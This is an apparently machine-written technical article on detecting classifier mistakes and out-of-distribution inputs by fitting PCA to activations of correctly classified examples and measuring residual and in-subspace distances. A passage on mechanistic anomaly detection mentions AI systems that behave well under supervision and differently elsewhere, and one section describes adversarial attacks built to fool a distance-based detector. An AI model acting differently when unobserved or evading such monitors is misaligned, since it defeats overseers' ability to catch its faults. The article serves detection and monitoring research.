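# Modelling the activations of correctly classified inputs with principal component analysis, and detecting inputs that fall outside them

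## Classifiers, hidden activations and the idea of a normal region

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are stacks of layers that each turn one list of numbers into another. Classifiers make mistakes and also receive pictures unlike those they were trained on, so the people who deploy them want to know when to trust an answer less than usual. One family of methods uses the network's internal numbers to detect these cases. The user collects the numbers that the network produces on examples it classifies correctly, fits a flat surface to them with principal component analysis (PCA), and treats a new input's large distance from that surface as a reason to doubt the network's answer.

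### From pixels to a probability

The main test case in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) is ViT-B/16, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection. The network receives a photograph as pixel values and processes it layer by layer. The list of numbers a layer produces for an input is called the input's *activation vector* at that layer. The last hidden layer of ViT-B/16, or *penultimate layer*, produces 768 numbers, so each photograph corresponds to a point in a space with 768 axes.

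The linear output layer then multiplies the activation vector by a table of learned weights and adds a constant for each class, which gives 1,000 class scores, called logits. The class with the highest logit is the predicted label. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total, which gives 1,000 positive numbers that sum to one. The largest of these is the *maximum softmax probability*, the standard confidence score. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed it as a point of comparison for later methods, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still found it hard to beat.

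A maximum softmax probability of 0.98 does not guarantee a 98% chance that the classifier is right. Softmax exponentiates the logits, so modest differences between them produce lopsided probabilities. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the top class gets a probability of 0.67, and raising its logit to 5 increases that to 0.98. The probabilities must also sum to one over the listed classes, which leaves no probability for "none of these".

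Hendrycks and Gimpel measured the effect on a small three-layer network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network misread only 1.69% of the test digits, but its average top probability was 86% on those misread digits, 92% on printed letters and 91% on random noise. Papernot and Frosst, in *How to know when machine learning does not know*, add that someone who tampers with an image can often choose the confidence of the wrong answer too.

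### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

A confidence score can be too high on every input and still be useful, provided that wrong answers score lower than right ones. The usual measure of this separation is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positive cases flagged against the share of negative cases wrongly flagged as the threshold moves. The area is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one.

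Suppose a classifier answers five questions. Its three right answers have confidence scores of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.70, and its two wrong answers have scores of 0.95 and 0.60. Of the six possible pairs of a right answer and a wrong one, the right answer has the higher score in four (0.90 and 0.70 are both below 0.95). The AUROC is therefore 4/6, or about 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

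ViT-B/16 labels 84.5% of the ImageNet validation photographs correctly, and Shin and Kim report an AUROC of 0.8783 for its maximum softmax probability. This means that about seven times in eight, a randomly chosen photograph that it classified correctly has a higher maximum probability than a randomly chosen one that it misclassified. The MNIST network has a higher AUROC, 0.97, despite the 86% probability it gives to its errors.

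AUROC does not depend on how rare the mistakes are, so Hendrycks and Gimpel also reported the area under the precision–recall curve, which reflects the share of flagged cases that are real mistakes. For the MNIST network this area was 48%, against 1.7% for random flagging. Averaged over thresholds, that means roughly one false alarm for every real mistake, even though the score's AUROC was 0.97.

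### Principal component analysis

The maximum softmax probability reduces the 768 numbers in the activation vector to one. Distance methods depend on the vector holding further information about whether the answer is right. Some evidence from language models supports this. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), classifiers trained on a model's internal activations separated correct from incorrect statements with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97, compared with 0.44 to 0.64 for methods that used only the model's outputs. However, those classifiers were trained on both right and wrong answers, and the task is harder for a method that uses only right answers.

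The method also needs a description of what 768-number vectors normally look like, and PCA is about the simplest available. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the technique to Pearson in 1901 and Hotelling in 1933. In 1991, Elman applied it to the hidden states of a simple recurrent network to follow their path as the network processed a sentence word by word.

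The procedure starts from a set of activation vectors. Subtract their average, so that the cloud of points sits around the origin. Find the direction along which the cloud spreads most, which is the first principal component. Then look among all directions at right angles to it for the one with the most remaining spread, and continue in the same way. Keep the first *k* directions and drop the rest. Each activation vector $h$ now has an approximation

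$$\hat{h} = \mu + V_k V_k^{\top}(h - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average vector and $V_k$ is a matrix with the *k* directions as its columns. Read from the right, the formula centres the vector, measures how far it reaches along each of the *k* directions, rebuilds it from those *k* measurements and puts the average back. All the approximations lie on one flat surface through $\mu$, the *principal subspace*: a line if *k* is 1, a plane if *k* is 2. No other flat surface of that dimension lies closer to the data, in average squared distance. The part of a centred vector that the approximation misses is its *residual*, and the length of the residual is the vector's distance from the surface.

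How large *k* should be depends on the purpose. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) describes rebuilding a vision model's activations from between 1 and 50 components to find out which directions carry the model's agreement with human judgements of similarity. For ViT-B/16, Shin and Kim found that even 256 components leave 27.8% of the variance unexplained. If the variance were spread equally over all 768 dimensions, 256 components would leave two thirds unexplained, so the variance is clearly concentrated in some directions, but not confined to a few.

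PCA also ranks directions by how much the activation vectors vary along them. It doesn't use class labels, and a direction with little variation can still affect which class the classifier predicts.

### Manifolds, and what to distrust

A manifold is a shape that looks like flat space up close. A circle is a one-dimensional manifold because any short piece of it is nearly a straight line, even though the whole circle needs two dimensions. The Earth's surface is a two-dimensional manifold.

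The *manifold hypothesis* for activations is that the vectors a network produces on natural inputs lie near a manifold with far fewer dimensions than the vectors themselves. *Curvature-based Comparison of Two Neural Networks* (2018) assumes a version of this for AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, in which the activation vectors of all images that get the same label lie on one manifold at a given layer. The manifold's dimension and shape are left to be measured. *Mitigating Manifold Departure* (2026), which concerns language models that also take images, assumes only that hidden states concentrate near the manifold, so a small fraction of normal states may lie away from it.

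If correct classifications occupy a limited region of activation space, we can monitor a classifier by learning that region from examples and distrusting any input whose activations fall outside it. Papernot and Frosst make a closely related argument and compare the check to admission control in computer security. They point out that machine learning assumes test inputs fall on the training manifold, yet a deployed model accepts any input in the right format. Their method stores the training activations instead of fitting a surface to them, and checks whether the ones nearest to a new input's activations have the label that the network predicts.

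*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) applies the idea to the oversight of AI systems, where the worry is that a model may behave well under supervision and differently elsewhere. Its detectors are trained on easy, correctly labelled examples and then flag departures from the usual pattern, without assuming in advance what triggers them. Shin and Kim apply the same restriction to image classifiers, fitting PCA only to training images that the network classified correctly.

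Real vectors never lie exactly on a fitted surface, so deciding which ones count as outside it requires a threshold. *Mitigating Manifold Departure* sets the threshold from the reference data. The user picks what fraction of normal states can be wrongly flagged, say 5%, and sets the threshold at the distance that 5% of the reference states exceed. The paper uses the distance to nearby stored states, but the rule works for any distance. It fixes the rate of false alarms in advance, as long as later normal inputs resemble the reference ones, but it doesn't fix the share of bad inputs that the threshold catches.

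The *canonical manifold* is a low-dimensional surface fitted to the activation vectors of correctly classified examples. An input is *off-manifold* if its activation vector lies unusually far from this surface. The term "canonical manifold" is not standard. Most papers on detection use the terms "feature subspace" or "reconstruction error", and *Newton Matching for Generative Modeling* (2026) uses "canonical manifold" for a set of velocity fields in generative modelling, which is an unrelated concept.

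The principal subspace is the simplest model of a canonical manifold, but it can include regions far from the data when the manifold is curved. Suppose the activation vectors lie around a circle. A single coordinate, the angle, locates any of them, but PCA needs two components to cover the circle, and these span the whole plane, including the empty middle. A vector at the centre is far from the data, yet its distance from the plane is zero. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) warns of the same error for raw inputs, where the principal subspace can include off-manifold directions if the data manifold is not exactly linear.

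For this reason, some researchers use PCA only as a first step. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) uses PCA to reduce the activations of the language model Llama 3.1 8B to 64 dimensions. It then averages the reduced activations for each concept in a sequence, such as the days of the week, and fits a smooth curve through the averages.

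### Three targets for one distance

Researchers have used distances of this kind to detect several sorts of input, and it is easy to mistake success with one for success with another. An *out-of-distribution input* comes from a different source than the training data. *Failure prediction* means giving the classifier's wrong answers lower trust scores than its right ones, on inputs from the same source as the training data. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the classifier err. Hendrycks and Gimpel posed failure prediction and out-of-distribution detection as separate problems, and left adversarial inputs to another paper.

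A digit classifier trained on MNIST shows how the categories come apart. The inputs below are invented for illustration.

| Input | Predicted label | Out-of-distribution? | Mistake on familiar input? | Adversarial? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear handwritten 7 from the MNIST test set | 7 | No | No | No |
| A hasty handwritten 7 from the same set | 1 | No | Yes | No |
| A 7 cut from a photograph of a house number | 7 | Yes | No | No |
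| A printed letter B | 8 | Yes | No | No |
| The clear 7 after an attacker has altered some pixels | 3 | Disputed | No | Yes |

The house number poses a problem for a single detector meant to catch both foreign inputs and errors. Flagging it correctly identifies a foreign input, but is a false alarm for errors because the classifier's answer was right. The letter B has no right answer among the ten digits. The hasty 7 comes from the usual source, and its activation vector may lie among those of ordinary 1s. In that case, measuring its distance from the normal region will not reveal the error. Shin and Kim acknowledge this limitation in their own detector.

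Even the plain softmax score detects some kinds of input better than others. On Hendrycks and Gimpel's MNIST network, it reached an AUROC of 0.97 for detecting the network's own mistakes and 0.96 for handwritten characters from other alphabets, but only 0.85 for printed letters.

Whether an adversarial example counts as out-of-distribution depends partly on the definition. Papernot and Frosst say it does, because no natural source produced the altered image. But the image still looks like an ordinary member of the training set, and sometimes its activations are also close to those of training images. *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks* (2022) reports how many of the training activations nearest each adversarial example came from the true class and how many from the wrongly predicted class. For attacks that keep the total pixel change small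 (the L1 and L2 attacks), the examples often had more neighbours from the true class, even near the last hidden layer.

Adversarial inputs also differ from a misread digit or a stray letter B because an attacker can design them with the detector in mind. Papernot and Frosst describe an attack on their own method that alters an image until its hidden activations resemble those of a training image from the wrong class.

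A single detector for several kinds of faulty input is still possible. Gorbett and Blanchard, in *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs*, trained one linear classifier on hidden and softmax vectors to detect corrupted, out-of-distribution, misclassified and adversarial inputs. But they trained it to recognise those faults, whereas a surface fitted only to the activations of correctly classified inputs uses no information about them.

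## Fitting the surface and measuring distance from it

Fitting the principal subspace takes one pass over labelled data and one matrix decomposition. The network's weights do not change.

1. Run labelled examples through the network. For each one, record the predicted label and the activation vector $h$ at one chosen layer.
2. Discard the examples that the network misclassified. This leaves $n$ vectors $h_1, \dots, h_n$ of $d$ numbers each.
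3. Compute the mean vector $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $C = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (h_i-\mu)(h_i-\mu)^{\top}$. The diagonal of $C$ holds the variance of each of the $d$ numbers, and the other entries record how pairs of numbers vary together.
4. Find the eigenvectors of $C$, which are the directions $v$ that satisfy $Cv = \lambda v$. These are the principal components, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the variance of the activation vectors along $v$. Keep the $k$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as the columns of $V_k$.
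5. For a new vector $h$, compute the residual $r = (I - V_k V_k^{\top})(h - \mu)$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and take its length.
6. Compute the same length for a second set of correctly classified examples, which played no part in the fitting. Choose a threshold that only a small share of them exceed, such as 5%.

With 768 numbers per vector and 256 components, checking a new input takes about 400,000 multiplications, a tiny fraction of the computation the network does to classify the image.

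### Distance off the surface and distance along it

A vector can be unusual because it lies off the subspace, or because it lies on the subspace but far from the other vectors. Let $t_i = v_i^{\top}(h-\mu)$ be the coordinate of the centred vector along the $i$-th principal component. The squared residual length $Q$ and the squared in-subspace distance $T^2$ are then

$$Q = \sum_{i=k+1}^{d} t_i^2, \qquad T^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{t_i^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

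$Q$ is the sum of the squared coordinates along the discarded components. $T^2$ is the same sum over the kept components, except that each square is divided by its component's eigenvalue, which is the variance along that component. A coordinate of 3 therefore adds 0.36 to $T^2$ where the standard deviation is 5, and 36 where it is 0.5.

Dividing the discarded coordinates by their eigenvalues as well would give the squared Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of how far a point lies from a cloud of data. But the last eigenvalues are often tiny. A displacement of 0.01 in a direction whose variance is one millionth adds 100 to the sum, although it hardly changes the vector. In *Statistical Process Control of Multivariate Processes*, a review of monitoring methods for chemical plants, MacGregor and Kourti (1995) warn that the last components mostly carry random noise, and that dividing by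 their small variances turns slight deviations into alarms. $Q$ avoids this problem by leaving the discarded coordinates undivided.

Suppose a layer produces three numbers per input. The correctly classified vectors have mean $\mu = (2, 1, 0)$, and their principal components are the three axes, with variances 4, 1 and 0.04. Keeping the first two components gives a horizontal plane, and the residual is a vector's height above or below it, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the vectors follow a normal distribution, thresholds of 6.0 for $T^2$ and 0.39 for the residual length each flag 5% of correctly classified inputs.

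| Vector | After subtracting $\mu$ | $T^2$ | Residual length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (4, 2, 0.1) | (2, 1, 0.1) | 2 | 0.1 | Passes both tests |
| B = (3, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | 0.25 | 1 | Fails the residual test |
| C = (12, 1, 0) | (10, 0, 0) | 25 | 0 | Fails the in-subspace test |
| D = (0, 1, 0) | (−2, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | Passes both tests |

B is five standard deviations off the plane, yet its $T^2$ is lower than that of A, an ordinary input. Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2020), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features*, compute a residual because an unfamiliar input can land among the familiar ones once PCA has reduced the vectors. C lies exactly on the plane, so its residual is zero, even though it is five standard deviations from the mean along the first axis.

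D comes from a misclassified input that neither test catches. Suppose the classifier tells cats from dogs. Half of the reference vectors come from photographs of dogs and cluster around 0.1 on the first axis, and the other half come from photographs of cats and cluster around 3.9. D comes from a photograph of a cat, but the network labels it a dog. The tests miss the error because D lies among the dog vectors, where its position is not unusual.

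The example makes the residual look more sensitive than it would be in a real layer, where $Q$ sums over hundreds of discarded directions. Suppose there were 256 of them, each with a variance of 0.04. A normal vector would then have a $Q$ of about 10.2, with a standard deviation of about 0.9. Pushing a vector off the subspace by 1, as with B, would raise its expected $Q$ by 1, which is barely more than one standard deviation, compared with five in the example.

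### From chemical plants to neural networks

Engineers developed both distances for factories, decades before anyone applied them to hidden activations. A plant's computers log hundreds of temperatures, pressures and flow rates, but operators traditionally charted only a few of them, one at a time. MacGregor and Kourti illustrate the weakness of this with two measures of product quality that have a correlation of −0.94. In their example, a customer complains about a batch whose two measurements each lie within their own 99% limits. When the measurements are plotted against each other, the batch falls well outside the ellipse that contains the normal batches.

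$T^2$ comes from Hotelling, in work that MacGregor and Kourti date to 1947. Jackson and Mudholkar (1979) supplied the tests for the residual in *Control Procedures for Residuals Associated with Principal Component Analysis*. They assumed that the covariance matrix is known, which is reasonable for a factory with a long record of normal output but harder to defend for a network layer with thousands of units. Westerhuis and Smilde (2000) monitor batch processes with the same pair under other names, a "D-statistic" for the part of the data that the model describes and a "Q-statistic" for the residuals. MacGregor and Kourti also call $Q$ the squared prediction error.

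MacGregor and Kourti fit PCA only to historical data from periods when the plant ran normally, which is the factory counterpart of discarding misclassified examples. They explain that a monitor needs both charts because $T^2$ detects unusually large variation of a familiar kind, while only $Q$ detects events absent from the reference data, which move the measurements off the plane. This scheme suits a classifier less well than a plant in a single steady state, because it uses a single mean and covariance to describe activations that form many clusters, ideally one per class.

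Sjögren and Trygg (2021) applied the residual to hidden layers under the name DIME in *Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks Using Distance to Modelled Embedding*. Starting from the manifold hypothesis, they approximate the region that the training activations occupy by a hyperplane. They use a singular value decomposition of the table of activation vectors instead of computing a covariance matrix. This gives the same directions as PCA if the mean is subtracted first. Their threshold is a percentile of the distances in a validation set. A chi-squared distribution would give the threshold directly if activations were normally distributed, but they consider that assumption too strong.

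As written, DIME's formulas do not subtract the mean, so the hyperplane passes through the origin. Part of the "variance" that the first direction explains is then the distance from the origin to the data. In the three-number example, the first component explains 79% of the variance around the mean but 86% of the squared length measured from the origin. A rule such as "keep 99% of the variance" can therefore select fewer components without centring. The lack of centring also distorts the in-plane distance, because the mean vector, which is the most typical point, would get a $T^2$ of 2 instead of 0.

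Sjögren and Trygg compared DIME with the in-plane distance and five other scores on three image collections and a task of labelling words by part of speech, using the area under the precision–recall curve. On average DIME scored 0.074 higher than the in-plane distance, 0.055 higher than the plain Mahalanobis distance and 0.060 higher than the maximum softmax probability, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The only significant differences were against two versions of the Mahalanobis distance that measure from class centres. DIME's advantage was more in avoiding very poor results. In some experiments it beat the in-plane and plain Mahalanobis distances by up to 50 percentage points, and neither ever beat it by that much.

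Sjögren and Trygg tried combining the two distances into one score by adding them in several ways and by taking the maximum, minimum or product of their percentiles, but none of these worked in preliminary experiments. Running a separate test on each distance is simpler, though it raises the number of false alarms. If two independent tests each flag 5% of normal inputs, at least one of them will flag 9.75%.

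### Choosing a layer and a scale

The user first has to pick a layer. A convolutional layer produces a grid of values for each filter, and Sjögren and Trygg average over each grid to get one number per filter. This shortens the vector but discards information about where in the picture something unusual occurred.

The choice of layer can decide whether the method works. Ndiour and colleagues tested the residual length on a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), using photographs of house numbers as the foreign inputs. The AUROC was 0.967 at the layer nearest the output, 0.485 at the next measured layer in, which is slightly worse than guessing, and 0.772 at the one after that. In a larger network trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the layer nearest the output did worse than the third one in, with AUROCs of 0.768 and 0.932. In Sjögren and Trygg's CIFAR experiments,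 the second-last block of layers had the best median result for every distance they tried, though DIME did almost as well with the last block.

None of this gives a rule that a user could apply without test cases. The penultimate layer is the default because the output layer turns that layer's vector into class scores, so an abnormality there is at least present in the input to the final decision. But earlier layers may contain evidence of unfamiliarity that later layers have removed.

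PCA also depends on the units of measurement, and MacGregor and Kourti advise scaling the variables in some meaningful way beforehand. For plant data, which include both temperatures and pressures, the usual choice is to give every variable a variance of 1. The activations of hidden units aren't physical measurements, but their ranges can differ, and those with large ranges dominate the leading components. If the third number in the worked example were ten times larger, its variance would rise from 0.04 to 4, and PCA would keep the first and third axes and discard the second. B would then lie exactly on the subspace and could be detected only by its $T^2$, which would be 25.25.

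Scaling every unit to a variance of 1 prevents this, but it also amplifies units that rarely respond, whose small variation may be noise. In the example, it would make all three axes equally important, so no plane would capture more of the variance than any other.

### Choosing the number of components

A common rule is to keep enough components to explain a given share of the variance. Sjögren and Trygg tried 90%, 95%, 99%, 99.9% and 100%, and found that 99% gave the highest median performance and the most consistent results. Keeping all the components performed worst. If the training vectors vary in all $d$ directions, this makes the residual exactly zero for every input. Otherwise, the residual only measures movement in directions where the training data had no variation.

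The $k$ needed to explain a given share of variance varies widely. In the CIFAR-10 network of Ndiour and colleagues, the layer nearest the output has 512 numbers, but the training vectors vary in only 85 directions, and 29 components explain 99.5% of the variance. In the measured layer before it, the same share takes 239 of 256 components. In ViT-B/16, 256 of 768 components explain only 72.2%. Part of the difference between the two networks probably comes from the number of classes. The averages of ten classes can differ in at most nine directions, whereas the averages of ImageNet's 1,000 classes can differ in all 768.

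The exact value of $k$ matters more for some networks than for others. Shin and Kim varied $k$ over a wide range on five networks and measured how well the plain residual length ranked right answers above wrong ones. The AUROC changed by 0.014 on the least sensitive network and by 0.151 on the most sensitive.

Another problem with an explained-variance rule is that it selects a $k$ that describes normal data well, which may not be the $k$ that best separates normal data from faults. Ndiour and colleagues chose their share of variance using a separate collection of foreign images. This tunes $k$ for detection, but they can then no longer claim that the method needs no examples of unfamiliar inputs.

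### One surface or one per class

A single subspace for all classes can cover regions that no class occupies. In the cat-and-dog example, the overall mean, (2, 1, 0), lies midway between the clusters, where there are hardly any training vectors. But both of its distances are zero, so it counts as the most normal point.

The alternative is to fit a separate mean and subspace to each class and compare a new vector with those of its predicted class. The dogs cluster around 0.1 on the first axis. If their variance along it is 0.39, the midpoint has a $T^2$ of about 9.3 relative to either class, which exceeds a threshold of 6.0, so it is rejected whichever class is predicted. Ndiour and colleagues recommend fitting by class when the clusters are well separated, and fitting a single subspace when there are many classes, few examples of each, or no labels.

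Fitting a covariance matrix to each class takes a lot of data, because the $n$ centred vectors of a class extend in at most $n-1$ directions. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance* (Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc, 2022) uses a network for it that produces vectors of 1,664 numbers. A covariance matrix fitted to one of those classes has zero variance in at least 1,165 directions. Almost any new image of the class would have a nonzero component in those directions, only because 500 images were too few to show how the class varies.

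Some methods give each class its own mean but pool the deviations from those means into one covariance matrix. This uses all the data to estimate the matrix, but it assumes that every class has the same shape. Ndiour and colleagues checked this assumption on a small network that classified four handwritten digits, with only three units in its penultimate layer so that they could plot the activations. The assumption failed even in this simple case, because one of the digits spread mainly along an axis of its own. Maciejewski and colleagues compared separate, pooled and simplified covariance matrices on several image collections and found that none was best on all of them.

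Fitting even a single surface takes many more examples than the vector has dimensions. Maciejewski and colleagues simulated training and test vectors from the same 2,000-dimensional normal distribution, estimated the mean and covariance from 5,000 training vectors, and computed Mahalanobis distances. The training vectors necessarily have a typical distance of $\sqrt{2000}$, or about 45. The test vectors were much further out, and an outlier had to lie beyond a distance of about 62 to stand apart from them. With 20,000 training vectors, that threshold fell to about 50. A network trained on CIFAR-10 showed the same kind of gap between its training and test images.

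Their simulation is close to a worst case for PCA, because all 2,000 directions had the same variance, leaving no low-dimensional structure to find. When they gave 1,000 of the dimensions a correlation of 0.5 and left the outliers uncorrelated, the outliers became far easier to separate. This is consistent with the idea that the residual responds to broken correlations. But the residual has the same bias towards its training data. PCA fits the surface as closely as it can to the vectors it is given, so new vectors from the same source lie further from it on average. A threshold taken from the fitting data will therefore produce more false alarms than intended, which is why the last step of the procedure uses a second set of examples.

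### What keeping only correct examples changes

DIME uses the whole training set and needs no labels. Discarding the misclassified examples changes the fitted surface to a degree that depends on how many there are. Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the examples are errors. Write $\mu_c$ and $C_c$ for the mean and covariance of the correct examples, and $\mu_e$ and $C_e$ for those of the errors. The covariance matrix of the full set is then

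$$C_{\text{all}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,C_c + \varepsilon\, C_e + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)(\mu_e-\mu_c)(\mu_e-\mu_c)^{\top}.$$

Both terms involving the errors shrink in proportion to $\varepsilon$. Many networks end training with close to 100% accuracy on the training data, which leaves little to discard.

The three-number example shows how large the effect of including errors can become in an extreme case, where all errors lie about 1 above the plane, like B, with the same spread as the correct examples. Real errors would hardly all lie on the same side. If the network misclassifies one training example in a thousand, including the errors raises the variance of the third axis from 0.04 to 0.041, and B is still 4.9 standard deviations from the mean. If it misclassifies 15.5% of the examples, as ViT-B/16 does on the ImageNet validation photographs, the variance rises to 0.17 and the mean moves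 towards the errors, so B is only two standard deviations away.

Discarding errors matters even more when setting the threshold. Suppose the user sets the threshold to flag 5% of a held-out set in which 15.5% of the examples are errors. Even if every flagged example were an error, the threshold would catch only about a third of the errors (5 out of every 15.5). Removing the errors from the set before choosing the threshold avoids this limit.

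Held-out examples have another advantage over training examples. A network can memorise a difficult or mislabelled training picture and classify it "correctly", even though it would have failed on a similar picture it had never seen. The memorised picture's activation vector then counts as normal. A correct answer on a held-out picture is better evidence that the network processed it in a way that works on new inputs.

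However, held-out data are scarce. ImageNet has 50,000 validation photographs, of which ViT-B/16 classifies about 42,000 correctly. That is plenty for estimating one mean and covariance matrix in 768 dimensions, but it is only about 42 per class. Shin and Kim use validation photographs to calibrate their own detector, not to fit it. They do fit one of their comparison methods, a variant of PCA without a separate model for each class, to correctly classified validation photographs. Anyone who both fits and calibrates on held-out data has to split them, because the threshold must be set on examples that were not used for fitting.

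The filter also biases the surface toward classes that the network nearly always gets right. A class it often gets wrong contributes fewer vectors, and PCA weights every vector equally, so the surface fits that class less closely. Its correctly classified members will tend to have longer residuals and set off more false alarms.

### Errors that stay inside the subspace

D's failure to register in the example is an instance of a general property. Take any activation vector $h$ and move it within the subspace, to $h + V_k a$ for some list of $k$ numbers $a$. The columns of $V_k$ are at right angles to each other and have length 1, so $V_k^{\top}V_k = I$, and

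$$(I - V_kV_k^{\top})V_k a = V_k a - V_k a = 0.$$

Moving an activation by $V_k a$ within the subspace leaves the residual unchanged, however large the move, but generally changes the class scores. At the penultimate layer, the scores change by $WV_k a$, where $W$ is the matrix of output weights, and this can be enough to change the predicted label. The residual therefore can't be used to detect errors that consist of a move inside the subspace.

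Such errors are not rare, because training tends to pull the classes apart. The directions that separate the classes then have a large variance, so PCA keeps them. Shin and Kim describe the leading components of their networks in this way. The residual therefore tends to exclude the directions in which one class turns into another. A mistake produces a long residual only if whatever caused it also moved the vector in a direction in which activations normally vary little.

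Adding the $T^2$ test limits how far a vector can move within the subspace before being flagged. The accepted region is then an ellipsoid around the mean, thickened slightly in the discarded directions. But all the classes lie inside it, and neither distance depends on the label the network predicts. Fitting a separate surface to each class takes the label into account and rejects vectors in the gaps between clusters. This doesn't help detect D, because the network labels D a dog and D lies in the middle of the dog cluster.

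The choice of $k$ determines which directions each test covers. Tamura and Tsujita observed this in *A Study on the Selection of Model Dimensions*, using a simulated chemical plant with 16 sensors. When one pressure sensor produced random noise, $Q$ was most sensitive with 13 components and $T^2$ with 14. They explain that the fourteenth component points roughly in the direction of the fault, so including it in the model moves the fault from the residual to the in-subspace distance. For a constant error in a flow sensor, the best values were 4 for $Q$ and 8 for $T^2$. The standard rules for choosing $k$ gave values between 2 and 8 for this plant, far too low for the best sensitivity to the faulty pressure sensor.

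B behaves the same way. With two components, it fails the residual test. With three, its residual is zero, but its $T^2$ rises from 0.25 to 25.25, so $T^2$ still detects it. A user who relied on the residual alone would miss B after adding the third component. Raising $k$ always enlarges the set of directions in which an activation can move without changing its residual.

Lowering $k$ causes a different problem. With only the first component, the residual includes normal variation along the second axis, so a threshold of 0.39 would reject about 70% of normal inputs, including A. Recalibrating brings the false-alarm rate back to 5% but raises the threshold to about 2. B's residual length is still 1 and its $T^2$ is still 0.25, so it now passes both tests.

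More components can also raise the false-alarm rate when the thresholds are set from too little data. Tamura and Tsujita designed their thresholds for 5% false alarms, but several of the models with many components produced about 40% on new data from normal operation. They had to double or triple the thresholds to bring the rate below 5%. Raising the thresholds loses some of the gain in sensitivity, although in their simulation the differences between values of $k$ were large enough that choosing the best one was still worthwhile.

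D passes whether $k$ is 1, 2 or 3. In each case its residual is zero and its $T^2$ is 1, because it differs from the mean by one standard deviation, along the first axis only.

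## Experiments on detecting inputs from outside the training distribution

Most tests of PCA distances mix held-out images from the same dataset as the training data with images from other datasets, then check whether the distance separates the two groups.

These studies fit the surface to all the training data, including examples the network misclassified. CANARY, which Shin and Kim built to detect a classifier's mistakes, uses only the correctly classified examples. None of these studies measures how much difference it makes to leave out the misclassified ones.

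### Small images and large ones

Ndiour and colleagues compared the residual length with the maximum softmax probability on three networks, the smallest with 0.27 million weights and the largest with 36.5 million. The residual outperformed the softmax score most clearly on the largest network, which they trained on CIFAR-100. On that network, the softmax score had an AUROC of 0.743 against photographs of house numbers and 0.847 against LSUN, a collection of scenes. The residual reached 0.932 and 0.984 at its best layer, the third from the output. On their CIFAR-10 network, the softmax score had higher AUROCs of 0.934 and 0.940, and the residual at the layer nearest the output improved on them by 0.033 and 0.013.

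When Ndiour and colleagues fitted their model of the activations using only a fifth of the CIFAR-100 training images, the AUROC of their scores fell by less than 0.01 in most cases, but by more than 0.05 in a few. They did not train the network on outlier images, whereas *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) is part of a line of work that does.

The residual did much worse on ImageNet. In *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2024) tested it on ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 2,048 numbers in its penultimate layer. The foreign images came from iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (scenes), and Textures (close-ups of surfaces). The AUROC was 0.88 for Textures, 0.52 for iNaturalist, and 0.45 for both SUN and Places. A value below 0.5 means that a foreign image lay closer to the subspace than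 a familiar one more than half the time.

The length of the activation vectors is part of the problem. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, an extended version of the earlier paper, show that images from outside the training distribution tend to produce vectors of a different length from those inside it. They argue that this makes the centring step work badly, because the mean of the training vectors is a poor centre for the outside ones. That can't be the whole explanation, since a shifted mean would normally make outside inputs easier to detect.

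A more direct reason may be that short vectors tend to have short residuals. Suppose a familiar photograph gives a vector of length 40 with a residual of 8, and a foreign one gives a vector of length 20 with a residual of 7. The familiar photograph looks more suspicious because its residual is larger, although that residual is only 20% of its vector's length, compared with 35% for the foreign one. If foreign vectors are often short, this would also explain AUROCs below 0.5.

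### Combining the residual with the class scores

One response to a weak residual is to combine it with the logits. ViM, a method from 2022 whose name stands for virtual-logit matching, does this by turning the residual into an extra class. The premise, as *WDiscOOD* (2023) summarises it, is that a detector can benefit both from information about particular classes and from information that has nothing to do with them. ViM multiplies the residual length $\lVert r\rVert$ by a constant $\alpha$ that brings it to the scale of the logits $\ell_c$, and puts the result through the softmax function along with them:

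$$\text{ViM} = \frac{e^{\alpha\lVert r\rVert}}{e^{\alpha\lVert r\rVert}+\sum_c e^{\ell_c}}.$$

The score works like a probability that the input belongs to none of the known classes, which the ordinary softmax lacks. With logits of 5, 1 and 0, the ordinary softmax gives the top class a probability of 0.98. The extra class gets a probability of 0.02 if the scaled residual is 1, and 0.73 if it is 6.

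Fang and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.858 for ViM on ResNet-50, compared with 0.820 for the maximum softmax probability. The gain comes mainly from textures, where ViM reaches 0.967 and the maximum softmax probability 0.796. On the other three collections, the two methods are within 0.02 of each other. On MobileNet, a smaller convolutional network, ViM does slightly worse on average than the maximum softmax probability (0.772 against 0.790).

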